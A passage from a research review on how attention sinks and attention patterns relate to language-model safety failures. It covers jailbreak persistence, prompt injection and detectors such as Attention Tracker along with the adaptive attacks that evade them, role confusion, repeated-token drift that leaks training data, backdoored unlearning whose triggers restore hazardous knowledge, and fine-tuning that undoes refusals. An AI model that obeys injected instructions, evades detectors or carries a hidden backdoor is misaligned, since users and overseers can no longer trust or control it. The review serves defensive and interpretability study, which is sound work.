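Compliance lasted longer once it was established. After Llama 2 7B and 13B had answered a second question, they answered 67% to 80% of the questions in turns three to five. But these figures cover only the few conversations in which the model had already complied twice. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) also reports a second-turn success rate above 75% in every model it tested. It counted only cases where the first attack had worked, and the second turn added new details to the same request.

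Yang and colleagues leave the internal mechanism to future work and don't link the jailbreak's persistence to sinks or saturation. A jailbreak is unlikely to persist in a sink at the first token, because later text cannot change that token's vectors. The heads that support refusal could still attend more to this sink in later turns, but only if something else in the conversation changed their queries or weakened the match with the new request.

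The model's earlier answer is a more likely cause. It remains in the conversation as an example of compliance, much as a reply in French makes more French likely. Jailbreaks that begin with invented dialogues exploit the same tendency. To test this, researchers could delete the attack from the first turn but keep the harmful answer, then keep the attack but delete the answer, and compare how often the model complies with the next request.

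A jailbreak can also persist in the sense that the same text works on many different requests. This kind of persistence has a measured link to attention, a correlation of 0.55 between a suffix's dominance and how widely it works. A suffix that supplies nearly all of a layer's output may have saturated some of its heads, but Ben-Tov and colleagues did not measure saturation. Their evidence does not point to the BOS sink either, because their defence stopped most of the attacks without changing attention to that token.

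## Does prompt injection succeed by taking attention from the user's instruction?

Prompt injection fits the attention account better than jailbreaking does, because the model drops one instruction and follows another, whereas a jailbroken model still has to answer the request that the jailbreak supposedly hides. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a line in the page tells the model to print a certain word instead. If the model prints only that word, the user's request has had no visible effect on the answer. Researchers have found that attention to the user's request often falls in such cases. It is harder to show that this fall causes the model to obey the injected instruction, because a model that is about to obey that instruction would attend to it anyway.

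### How Attention Tracker works

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured this fall and built a detector from it. They divided each input into an instruction *I*, such as a request to judge the attitude of a sentence, and the data *D* that the model should apply it to. For head *h* in layer *l*, they added up the attention weights that the last token of the input gives to the instruction:

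$$A^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Hung and colleagues chose the last token because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. In Llama 3 8B, when the data contained an injected instruction, the last token's total attention to the original instruction was much lower in some heads, and the lost attention had moved to the injected text. They call this the distraction effect. When they compared several styles of attack, the more successful styles left less attention on the original instruction.

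Many heads barely show the effect, so the detector needs a way to pick the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a certain word. They made an attack version of each sentence by adding a simple command to ignore that instruction. They then kept every head for which

$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, on normal inputs (*N*) and attacks (*A*). With their setting of *k* = 4, a head passes only if the two groups of attention values are very far apart. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads pass, or roughly three out of 1,024.

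The detector averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction to get a focus score, and flags any input that scores below a threshold. It adds little computation to running the model.

Hung and colleagues report the detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack more suspicious than a random harmless input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In five models, the detector scored 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which uses everyday tasks such as spam detection, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection of injections from the company deepset. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a classifier trained on many known attacks, scored 0.97 and 0.75 on the same tests.

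The deepset collection contains no user instructions, so Hung and colleagues paired every example with the same instruction, to say "xxxxxx". When they tried other instructions in a small Qwen2 model, the detector's AUROC was still 0.967 with the meaningless string "asfdsasd" and 0.965 with "today is tuesday". Neither gives the model a task that an injection could distract it from. The detector seems to respond to how strongly the data attracts attention, whether or not the model abandons an instruction.

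### Longer inputs and adaptive attacks

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on agents, which read emails, web pages and other tool results while they work. They point out that the released code doesn't compute the sum in the original paper. For each head, it computes the instruction's share of the attention that goes to the instruction and the data together:

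$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

Kawasaki and Lee used this ratio and selected heads with the same synthetic sentences. The table gives the AUROC for each model. The first two columns of figures come from Hung and colleagues, and the other three from Kawasaki and Lee.

| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
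| Phi-3 mini | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

On AgentDojo, where agents carry out tasks in banking or a workplace chat, the detector performed close to chance for most models. The test had only 51 samples, so the scores for individual models are uncertain, but the average of 0.57 is far below the 0.97 that Kawasaki and Lee measured on deepset.

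Selecting the heads on AgentDojo itself barely helped, raising the average to 0.62. A classifier that could give each head its own positive or negative weight reached 0.94. This seems to be because the attacks didn't all move attention in the same direction. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an attack was present, and Attention Tracker discards such heads by design. When Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data, a quarter of the heads changed direction too often to be interpreted individually. Still, injection in these longer inputs does not look like a simple loss of attention to the user's instruction.

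Their labels record whether the input contained an attack, not whether the model obeyed it, so the model may have resisted some of the attacks with normal focus scores.

That explanation doesn't work for the adaptive attacks in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025). Jia and colleagues ran an automated search for injections that would both control Qwen2 1.5B's answer and escape the detector Attention Tracker. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the share of attacks that the detector missed rose from zero to 66% when the search could change only the text before the injected instruction, and to 96% when it could also change the injected instruction itself. Every attack that escaped detection made the model carry out the injected task.

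On a second benchmark, made from MMLU, the detector missed every adaptive attack, but it had already missed 69% of ordinary attacks there despite an AUROC of 1.00. This was possible because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, and the threshold was in the wrong place.

A model can therefore obey an injection while the selected heads still give the user's instruction enough attention for the detector to classify the input as normal. This counts against the idea that these heads must stop attending to the instruction before the model obeys the injection. It doesn't rule out that other heads stop attending to it, since the detector uses very few heads and selects them using one simple kind of attack.

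Keeping attention off the injected text may be harder. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method that uses attention to find which text caused an output, was tested against a similar adaptive attack. The attacker had trouble reducing attention to the injected text enough to avoid being traced while still controlling the output. The two results are consistent, because the model must attend to the injected instruction to follow it but can do so while still attending to the user's.

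### Cause or accompaniment

The distraction effect also appears in models fine-tuned to resist injection. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, strengthened an attack against successive checkpoints from such fine-tuning. As the attack improved, the final model's attention moved from the user's instruction to the injection. This is a correlation too, since a better attack could change both the attention and the answer.

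*IterInject* (2026) provides some causal evidence from a knockout experiment in Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking attention to the injected text in a band of middle-to-late layers stopped 32% of 28 otherwise successful attacks, compared with 14% for early layers and 11% for the last ones. So attention to the injection in that band matters, although most of the attacks still succeeded. The experiment has the same ambiguity as the knockouts of jailbreak suffixes, because blocking attention to the injection also raises the weights on the user's instruction.

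In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find when it becomes fixed whether a model will comply or resist. They gave models the role of a customer service agent, then told them in the user's message to abandon it. When a model complied, they replaced its vector at the last token of the prompt with the average vector from runs where it resisted.

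In Qwen3-4B, replacing the vector had little effect up to layer 18 but worked in 80% to 90% of cases in the late layers, even though a simple classifier could detect the attack from the first layer onwards. Early replacement probably fails because later attention blocks copy information from the attack text again, which restores what the experimenters removed.

At layer 24, replacing the whole vector reversed about 90% of successful attacks, but replacing only that layer's attention output reversed 21%. Most of the information that led to compliance must therefore have reached the last position earlier, through the attention blocks of previous layers. The experiment does not show whether the user's or deployer's instruction lost attention in those blocks. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the method did no better than random noise of the same size.

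### What defensive instructions do to attention

If injected text competes with other instructions for attention, a defensive instruction should work better the more attention it draws. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) offers a small test of this, using language models that grade students' answers, where a student can add text asking for a high score. Across five models, 30 questions and three kinds of attack, the added text raised the score in 56.9% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted two of the three kinds almost completely, but not the third, which filled the answer with invented examples of generous grading.

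Li and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads and layers of Qwen3-4B. The injected text received more attention than the grading rubric, and attention to the rubric fell slightly. They then added one of three defensive instructions to the prompt.

| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it drew | Attention to the injection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's text as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
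| Check for adversarial content | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Final constraint on the grade | After the answer | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

The final constraint drew the most attention but reduced attention to the injection much less than the instruction placed before the answer did. The first two drew almost the same amount, yet one was about twice as effective. If the instructions and the injection simply shared a fixed total of attention, an instruction that took more should leave less for the injection.

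This single case study measured success by attention to the injection, not by the final grade. Averaging over every head could also hide competition for attention in a few of them. But position might matter more than the amount of attention because, under the causal mask, only an instruction placed before the student's answer can change the vectors of the answer's tokens. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the early instruction frames the student's text as data before the model reads it. On this view, the model's representation of the injected text is what matters, and attention may follow from it.

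### Injected text that looks like the user's

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) attribute the success of prompt injection mainly to how the model represents the injected text. Chat templates mark each part of a conversation with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, and many models have a further role for their own reasoning. Developers train models to give these roles different authority, so that a model should follow a command from the user but not one in a tool result. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the role largely from how the text sounds rather than from the marks around it. On this account, a command in a web page succeeds because the model represents it as if the user had written it.

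To measure this, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. They took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the marks of all five roles in turn. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only what the marks did to the vectors, whereas training on real conversations could have taught it that users ask questions and that reasoning sounds like analysis. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the user role's probability "Userness" and the reasoning role's "CoTness", after chain of thought.

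They applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model. With the correct marks, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, and the user's text 3%. Without any marks, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as the user's, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of 2%. They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, marking text written by users as tool output, as happens when an attacker writes a command into a web page. The average Userness of that text stayed between 76% and 88%.

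A probe might detect a similarity that the model never uses. Ye and colleagues therefore tested whether the probe's readings predict the model's behavior, using an attack that adds invented reasoning in the model's own style. The attack made about 60% of harmful requests succeed in six OpenAI models, even when the invented reasons were absurd. When another language model rewrote the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the average CoTness in the model they probed fell from 79% to 29%.

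For ordinary prompt injection, they placed one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, inside 212 different framings. Some framings stated that the text came from the user. They measured Userness only on the command, so the scored words were always the same. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role.

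This is strong evidence that a model's representation of a text's source correlates with whether the model obeys the text, but the framings could also affect the model in other ways. A framing that claims to speak for the user may both raise Userness and be more persuasive. The rewriting experiment has the same weakness, because removing a model's characteristic phrases might make the argument less effective for other reasons.

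### Editing the role signal

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) changed the signal directly. They first used a probe to distinguish a command the user wants carried out from the same command inside a note the user wants summarised. The probe achieved an AUROC of about 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks were misleading. Models can therefore represent the difference between instructions and data when the user's request makes it clear. This suggests that role confusion depends on the cues available, which is consistent with the findings of Ye and colleagues, whose tests set the role marks against the style of the text.

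Yu and colleagues then estimated the direction that separates instructions from data and reduced each vector's component along it. In a controlled test with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on harmless tasks unchanged. In another test, the model had to fill in the details of a tool call, and the rate at which it used the attacker's details fell from 88% to 12%.

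They also reduced attack success on AgentDojo by editing the vectors of the injected text, while edits at random positions had little effect. For that test, however, they took the direction from the difference between runs that the attacker hijacked and runs in which the model resisted, so it may capture much more than the role of the text.

Role confusion and the distraction effect could be parts of the same process. If some heads attend to instructions from the user, an injected command whose vector resembles the user's text would get a high score and draw attention away from the real request. Researchers could test this by editing the role signal in the injected text and checking whether attention returns to the user's instruction before the answer changes.

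### Attention and role signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared the two kinds of signal directly. They gave Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless texts in the same template. Language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, meaning that the attacked model's answer followed the injected instruction. Gupta and Tembey then calculated how well five internal signals separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless texts.

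| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Readout of attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

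Attention was the best signal of a successful attack in both models. In Qwen's selected heads, the injected text received on average 81% of the attention split between it and the user's task when the attack succeeded, and 48% when it failed. The figures for Gemma were 77% and 52%. This also helps explain the poor scores on tests that ignore whether the attack succeeded, because a failed attack may never have drawn much attention.

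The last two signals in the table were better at detecting failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack produces a strong internal sign and is also easier for the model to reject. As with jailbreaks, recognising an attack is different from resisting it. For detecting attacks of either kind, the exposure probe did best overall in Qwen (0.836, against 0.794 for attention) and the presence probe did best in Gemma (0.935, against 0.707).

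The comparison is less fair to the role account than to the attention account. Gupta and Tembey put the attacks in a user message, so they measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured how much a tool result resembled the user's text. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with stronger versions that added a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling one. That sentence might draw attention whether or not it affects the answer.

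Even a perfect comparison of this kind could not show which signal is closer to the cause. Attention at the last token may predict success so well because the model is already about to follow the injected instruction and has to attend to it to do so. A role signal could act earlier in the causal chain and still predict the outcome less accurately.

### A contest between texts, not with the sink

Attention sinks contribute little to these findings. A sink outside both texts, such as the BOS token, scales down all the other weights in a head by the same factor, so that factor cancels out of the focus ratio. Gupta and Tembey used this ratio, so their result concerns how heads divide attention between the user's task and the injected text, and a stronger BOS sink could not have produced it within a head. Hung and colleagues instead used a plain sum, which a stronger sink would lower even if the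 injected text gained no attention.

A sink could still affect the answer by making some heads dormant and leaving others active. The focus score would not reflect this, because it gives every selected head equal weight. A head with 97% of its attention on BOS may add almost nothing to the output, but it counts as much as a head that attends only to the two texts.

None of these studies measured saturation. A very low focus score means that, of the attention going to the instruction and the data, nearly all goes to the data, including the injected text. That attention may be spread over hundreds of tokens, so a low score does not establish saturation. Dilution by length seems to be a minor factor in short inputs, since Hung and colleagues found that lengthening harmless data lowered the focus score much less than proportionally. Long tool results may differ, but the AgentDojo test does not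 separate the effect of their length from that of their content.

The attention account therefore describes successful injections fairly well, at least in short, structured prompts. The injected text receives most of the attention in certain heads, and blocking that attention sometimes stops the attack. But the account doesn't explain why those heads attend more to the injected text. The role account suggests that they do so because the text resembles something the model has learned to obey.

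## Have attention sinks themselves been tied to safety failures?

Few researchers have blamed a safety failure on the attention sink itself. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* covers more than 210 studies but gives safety and robustness one short paragraph. The studies that do make the connection concern different failures, including a model that strays from the task while repeating a word, supposedly erased knowledge that comes back, and fine-tuning that undoes a model's refusals. In each case, the sink may have been the cause of the failure, a convenient place for an attacker to intervene, or only a sign that something else had changed.

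### Asking a model to repeat a word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that when ChatGPT was told to repeat a single word, it eventually drifted into other text, some of it memorised from its training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, linked this kind of drift to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head in the first layer returns that token's own value. Now suppose that a prompt of *k* tokens is followed by *n* copies of one word. The copies enter the first layer with identical vectors and so have the same value vector, *v*. If no two scores in a head differ by more than Δ, the prompt's total weight at the last copy is

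$$w \le \frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta}+n}$$

The remaining weight, 1 − *w*, all goes to copies of *v*. As *n* grows, the prompt's share of the attention is diluted and the output for a late copy approaches *v*, which is what the head would return if the word were the first token in the input. With a five-token prompt and equal scores, 500 copies leave the prompt with 1% of the attention. Yona and colleagues proved that this convergence holds through the whole transformer.

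In the next layer or two, one or two neurons in a feed-forward block respond to whatever looks like a first token and give it massive activations. The repeated words then become attention sinks. Yona and colleagues found such neurons in four models.

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Neurons responsible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
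| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

When they set these neurons to zero, the vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated words became much shorter. Their repair instead records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, which normally has no sink, and copies that value to every later token. The first token keeps its sink, which matters because Ran-Milo proved that softmax heads need one for some tasks. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points in the three models tested.

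In examples from LLaMA 1, the repair reduced the drift even though the number of repeated words stayed the same. Dilution alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the circuit very probably helps cause it. It is less clear whether the extra attention causes the drift, because the repair also stops massive activations from hiding a token's content from later layers. The model may instead drift because those layers can't identify the word being repeated.

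The circuit doesn't explain every case. Some words never became sinks in Llama 2, however often they were repeated, and the way its first layer detects the first token was specific to that model. Yona and colleagues also found groups of different tokens that activate the same neurons, so a filter that only blocks repetition would miss some inputs.

### From drift to leaked training data

The link between sinks and leaked data is much weaker. Yona and colleagues say they don't know how a sink would make a model reveal its training data. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, which is not one of the four models in the table. After 50 repeats, it produced a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page from its training data. Such material is common, so a paraphrase of it is poor evidence of memorisation.

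Some newer models still drift. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The paper did not try to extract training data. It cites an earlier result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which 44% of 3,750 attempts drifted but only 0.35% of the tokens produced after the drift were verbatim training data. These tests looked only at the models' output, so they don't replicate the finding about the sink circuit.

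*Overflip* (2026) shows that repetition can also make safety classifiers change their verdict. The classifier reads its verdict from one special token, and the attack concentrated that token's attention on repeated parts of the text. The normalised entropy of its attention fell from about 0.95 to as low as 0.3 within the first one to five steps. This is a move towards saturation, but probably not through the circuit that Yona and colleagues found. That circuit depends on a causal mask, which would hide the rest of the text from the first token. The special token usually comes first, so these classifiers must work without that mask.

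*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) proposes that sinks directly cause errors in models that also take images. Its attack alters an image to create extra sinks and make the model describe things that aren't there.

### Erased knowledge that comes back

A jailbreak that persists in a conversation usually depends on text still in the context, so starting a new conversation removes it. Training can create a backdoor, which is more durable because it is stored in the model's parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that can appear in any conversation, but only when the input contains a trigger.

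Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, built backdoors into unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They assumed an attacker who controls this training and then releases the model as safe. The model seems to have forgotten the material, but a short trigger phrase brings it back.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model had to forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives its scores, out of 100, for reciting passages and answering questions about the books. The last two rows use the model from the third row.

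| Model or test | Reciting, no trigger | Reciting, trigger | Questions, no trigger | Questions, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 99.7 | 45.8 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Backdoor, trigger at the start | 0.0 | 90.7 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Backdoor, trigger in the middle | 0.3 | 1.5 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| Backdoor, trigger at the end | 0.9 | 0.5 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
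| Three irrelevant tokens before the trigger | 0.6 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 42.1 |
| Attention to the first eight tokens blocked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 40.8 |

The attack also restored hazardous knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of biology that could help someone cause harm, a backdoored Qwen2.5-14B scored 35% without the trigger and 70% with it, compared with 80% before unlearning.

Shang and colleagues conclude that sinks are a key mechanism, because a trigger at the start benefits from the attention that sinks attract. The table clearly shows that the trigger's position matters, at least for reciting passages, but the evidence that the sink is the reason is much less convincing.

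The trigger begins just after the BOS token, which is the main sink, but Shang and colleagues count all the first eight tokens as sinks. When the trigger was present, the value vectors at these positions were longer after backdoor training than in the original model, so these positions had started to behave less like sinks and more like informative tokens.

Blocking attention to the first eight tokens also doesn't show whether sinks are involved, because those tokens include most or all of the trigger. A model that can't attend to the trigger should not respond to it in either case. A fairer test would block only the BOS token and leave the trigger visible.

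The causal mask is another possible explanation. A trigger can change the vectors of only the tokens that follow it, so a trigger at the start can affect the whole question. With a later trigger, the tokens before it keep the vectors the unlearning gave them. This would favour early triggers even in a model without sinks.

It wouldn't explain why three extra tokens are enough to stop the recitation. Those tokens move the start of the trigger only from position 2 to position 5, which is still inside the region that Shang and colleagues call the sink. The model may simply have learned to expect the trigger exactly where it appeared during training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that positional information can act as a trigger without any special text. In that attack, an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor by growing long enough, and a user could easily mistake the result for a model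 forgetting its instructions.

Shang and colleagues also tested ordinary backdoors, without unlearning, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Triggers at the start, middle and end worked about equally well in all four tasks. In the task where the backdoor made the model refuse, they worked 98% to 100% of the time. Sinks therefore don't give early triggers a general advantage. At most, sinks are a convenient place for a trigger that has to compete with unlearning. Training the backdoor with the trigger after a fixed stretch of neutral text would test this.

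### Would a sink survive further training?

If a backdoor did depend on a sink, removing the sink by fine-tuning the model would be difficult. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026), which studies how language models lose ability with text when developers adapt them to images, measures a sink's lead over all the other tokens as the logarithm of its odds. If the sink has weight *a* before fine-tuning and *a*′ after it, then

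$$\log\frac{a'}{1-a'} \;\ge\; \log\frac{a}{1-a} - B$$

where *B* is the largest amount by which fine-tuning changes any other token's score relative to the sink's. A sink with a weight of 0.9 has a lead of about 2.2. If *B* is 1, the lead remains at least 1.2 and the weight at least 0.77. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning hardly changes how common sinks are.

But fine-tuning could still remove a backdoor while leaving the sink in place, because it can change what the trigger adds to a head's output, or how later layers respond to that addition, without affecting the sink's lead over other tokens.

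### Fine-tuning that undoes refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and a small share of harmful examples in that data can undo the model's refusals. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, looked for signs of this in the sinks. They gave a model harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then harmful requests paired with refusals, and calculated for each head

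$$d_h = \bar s_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \bar s_h(\text{refusals})$$

Here *s̄<sub>h</sub>* is the average weight that other tokens give to the sink in head *h*. Liu and colleagues call *d<sub>h</sub>* the sink divergence. It was positive for about half the heads and negative for the other half, and they propose that the positive heads are the ones that learn harmful behaviour.

The evidence for this is weak. Any set of small differences scattered around zero will divide into positive and negative groups of similar size, so the split doesn't show that there are two kinds of head. In one experiment, the number of positive heads rose only from 553 to 580 when the share of harmful training examples rose from zero to a half. Harmful answers also differ from refusals in style and often in length, which could change the attention to the sink regardless of the head's function.

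Switching off the positive heads could have provided causal evidence, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. It says in one place that the model became less harmful and in another that it became more harmful.

The defence built on this idea nevertheless works well. *Surgery* adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

*H* is the number of heads and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes every positive divergence towards zero. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to new harmful requests. They also tried a different penalty, on how much larger each head's output was for harmful answers than for refusals.

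| Model | No defence | *Surgery* | Best of six other defences | Penalty on output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 17.2% | – |

*Surgery* hardly reduced accuracy on mathematics, and for Llama 3 accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. For Gemma 2, however, several other defences gave higher accuracy.

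The last column makes it doubtful that sinks are the cause. The penalty on output size doesn't involve sinks, and it assigned about half the heads to a different group, yet it gave most of the same protection. Both penalties require the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently, which may be what preserves the refusals. *Surgery* also lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data contained no harmful examples at all, so it may work partly as extra safety training.

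The direction of the penalty is hard to interpret too. If heads that attend to a sink are dormant, then *Surgery* makes heads more active on harmful answers than on refusals. This might help a model recognise harm, but Liu and colleagues don't test that. A useful control would apply the same penalty to attention on an ordinary token. If the model still refused harmful requests as often, the sink would be just one of many places where a model's response to harmful text can be measured and changed.

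## What happens when a model is built without attention sinks?

The most direct test of whether sinks make models ignore instructions would be to compare models with and without them. Since 2025, several companies have released models whose attention heads can switch off without using a real token as a sink. If sinks do make models ignore instructions, these models should follow instructions more reliably or be harder to attack than similar models with sinks.

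### Switching off a head without a sink

In an essay from 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

This is equivalent to adding a key that belongs to no token and has a score and value of zero (Wang, 2026, *Abstention and Noise Filtering*). The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one, and to almost zero if all their scores are far below zero.

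OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, have a learned number in place of the fixed 1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head pay no attention to any token. For head *h*, the formula is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

The learned sink term *b<sub>h</sub>* acts as the score of an imaginary token. It is the same for every query and every text, and setting it to zero gives Miller's formula.

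Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies its result. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, calculate the gate from the current token's normalised vector *x<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(x_i W) \odot \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is a value vector, *W* is a learned matrix, *σ* is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate. A head can have a separate gate for each coordinate of its output or a single gate for the whole output.

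Sigmoid attention, which Gu and colleagues used to remove sinks from small models, replaces softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately. The table shows all four designs with tokens A, B and C from the earlier example. For the gate, it gives the attention weights after multiplication.

| Design | Scores | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
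| Ordinary softmax | −4, −5, −6 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Extra 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| Extra 1 | −4, −5, −6 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Learned sink term of 6 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Gate of 0.027 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Sigmoid attention | −4, −5, −6 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

Lowering every score by six doesn't change the weights in ordinary softmax, but with the extra 1 in the denominator, it reduces a head's output to nearly zero. A has about 2.7 times the weight of B in every row, so these designs, like an ordinary sink, weaken a safety rule (A) and a request to break it (B) by the same proportion.

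The designs differ in what can switch the head back on. A strong match between the rule and the query can outweigh a learned sink term, just as it can outweigh an ordinary sink. But a gate value of 0.027 keeps the rule's weight below 0.03, however high its score. The gate depends only on the current token's vector, so it could in principle stay shut no matter how well the rule matches the query. Earlier layers may already have added information about the rule to that vector, though, and the gate could respond to it.

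Long inputs also affect the designs differently. A learned sink term of 6 gets 97% of the attention alongside A, B and C, but only 4% alongside 10,000 tokens that each score 0. A head with such a term therefore needs lower token scores to stay dormant in a long text, while a gate works the same at any length. In sigmoid attention, 10,000 tokens that each score −5 have a total weight of about 67, so the head can become too active unless the scores fall as the text grows.

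The learned term in gpt-oss also changes the effect of a learned constant in the model's value vectors. In ordinary attention, such a constant always adds the same amount to the output because the attention weights sum to one. In gpt-oss, its contribution shrinks as the imaginary token takes more attention, as gokamoda (2026) shows in a derivation published on a personal website. Later layers could therefore detect how dormant a head is, although the derivation doesn't show that they use this information.

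### Does the sink disappear?

A head may keep using the first token even when it has another way to switch off. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, written by one of the discoverers of attention sinks, describes small models trained for streaming long texts. The model with Miller's extra 1 still needed several initial tokens in its cache to work properly, which suggests that it was using them as sinks. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token.

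*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports mixed results for a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss. In some heads, the term took most of the attention that would have gone to a sink, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. The term also didn't consistently improve perplexity, so the final design leaves it out.

This differs from Gu and colleagues' experiment, in which an extra key with a value of zero completely replaced the first token as a sink, possibly because their extra key produced a different score for each query, whereas the learned term has the same score for all of them. A model may need a score that varies by query in some heads.

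Gating reduced sinks much more reliably in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which compared over 30 variants using two kinds of model. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. It sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The other was an ordinary dense model with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens.

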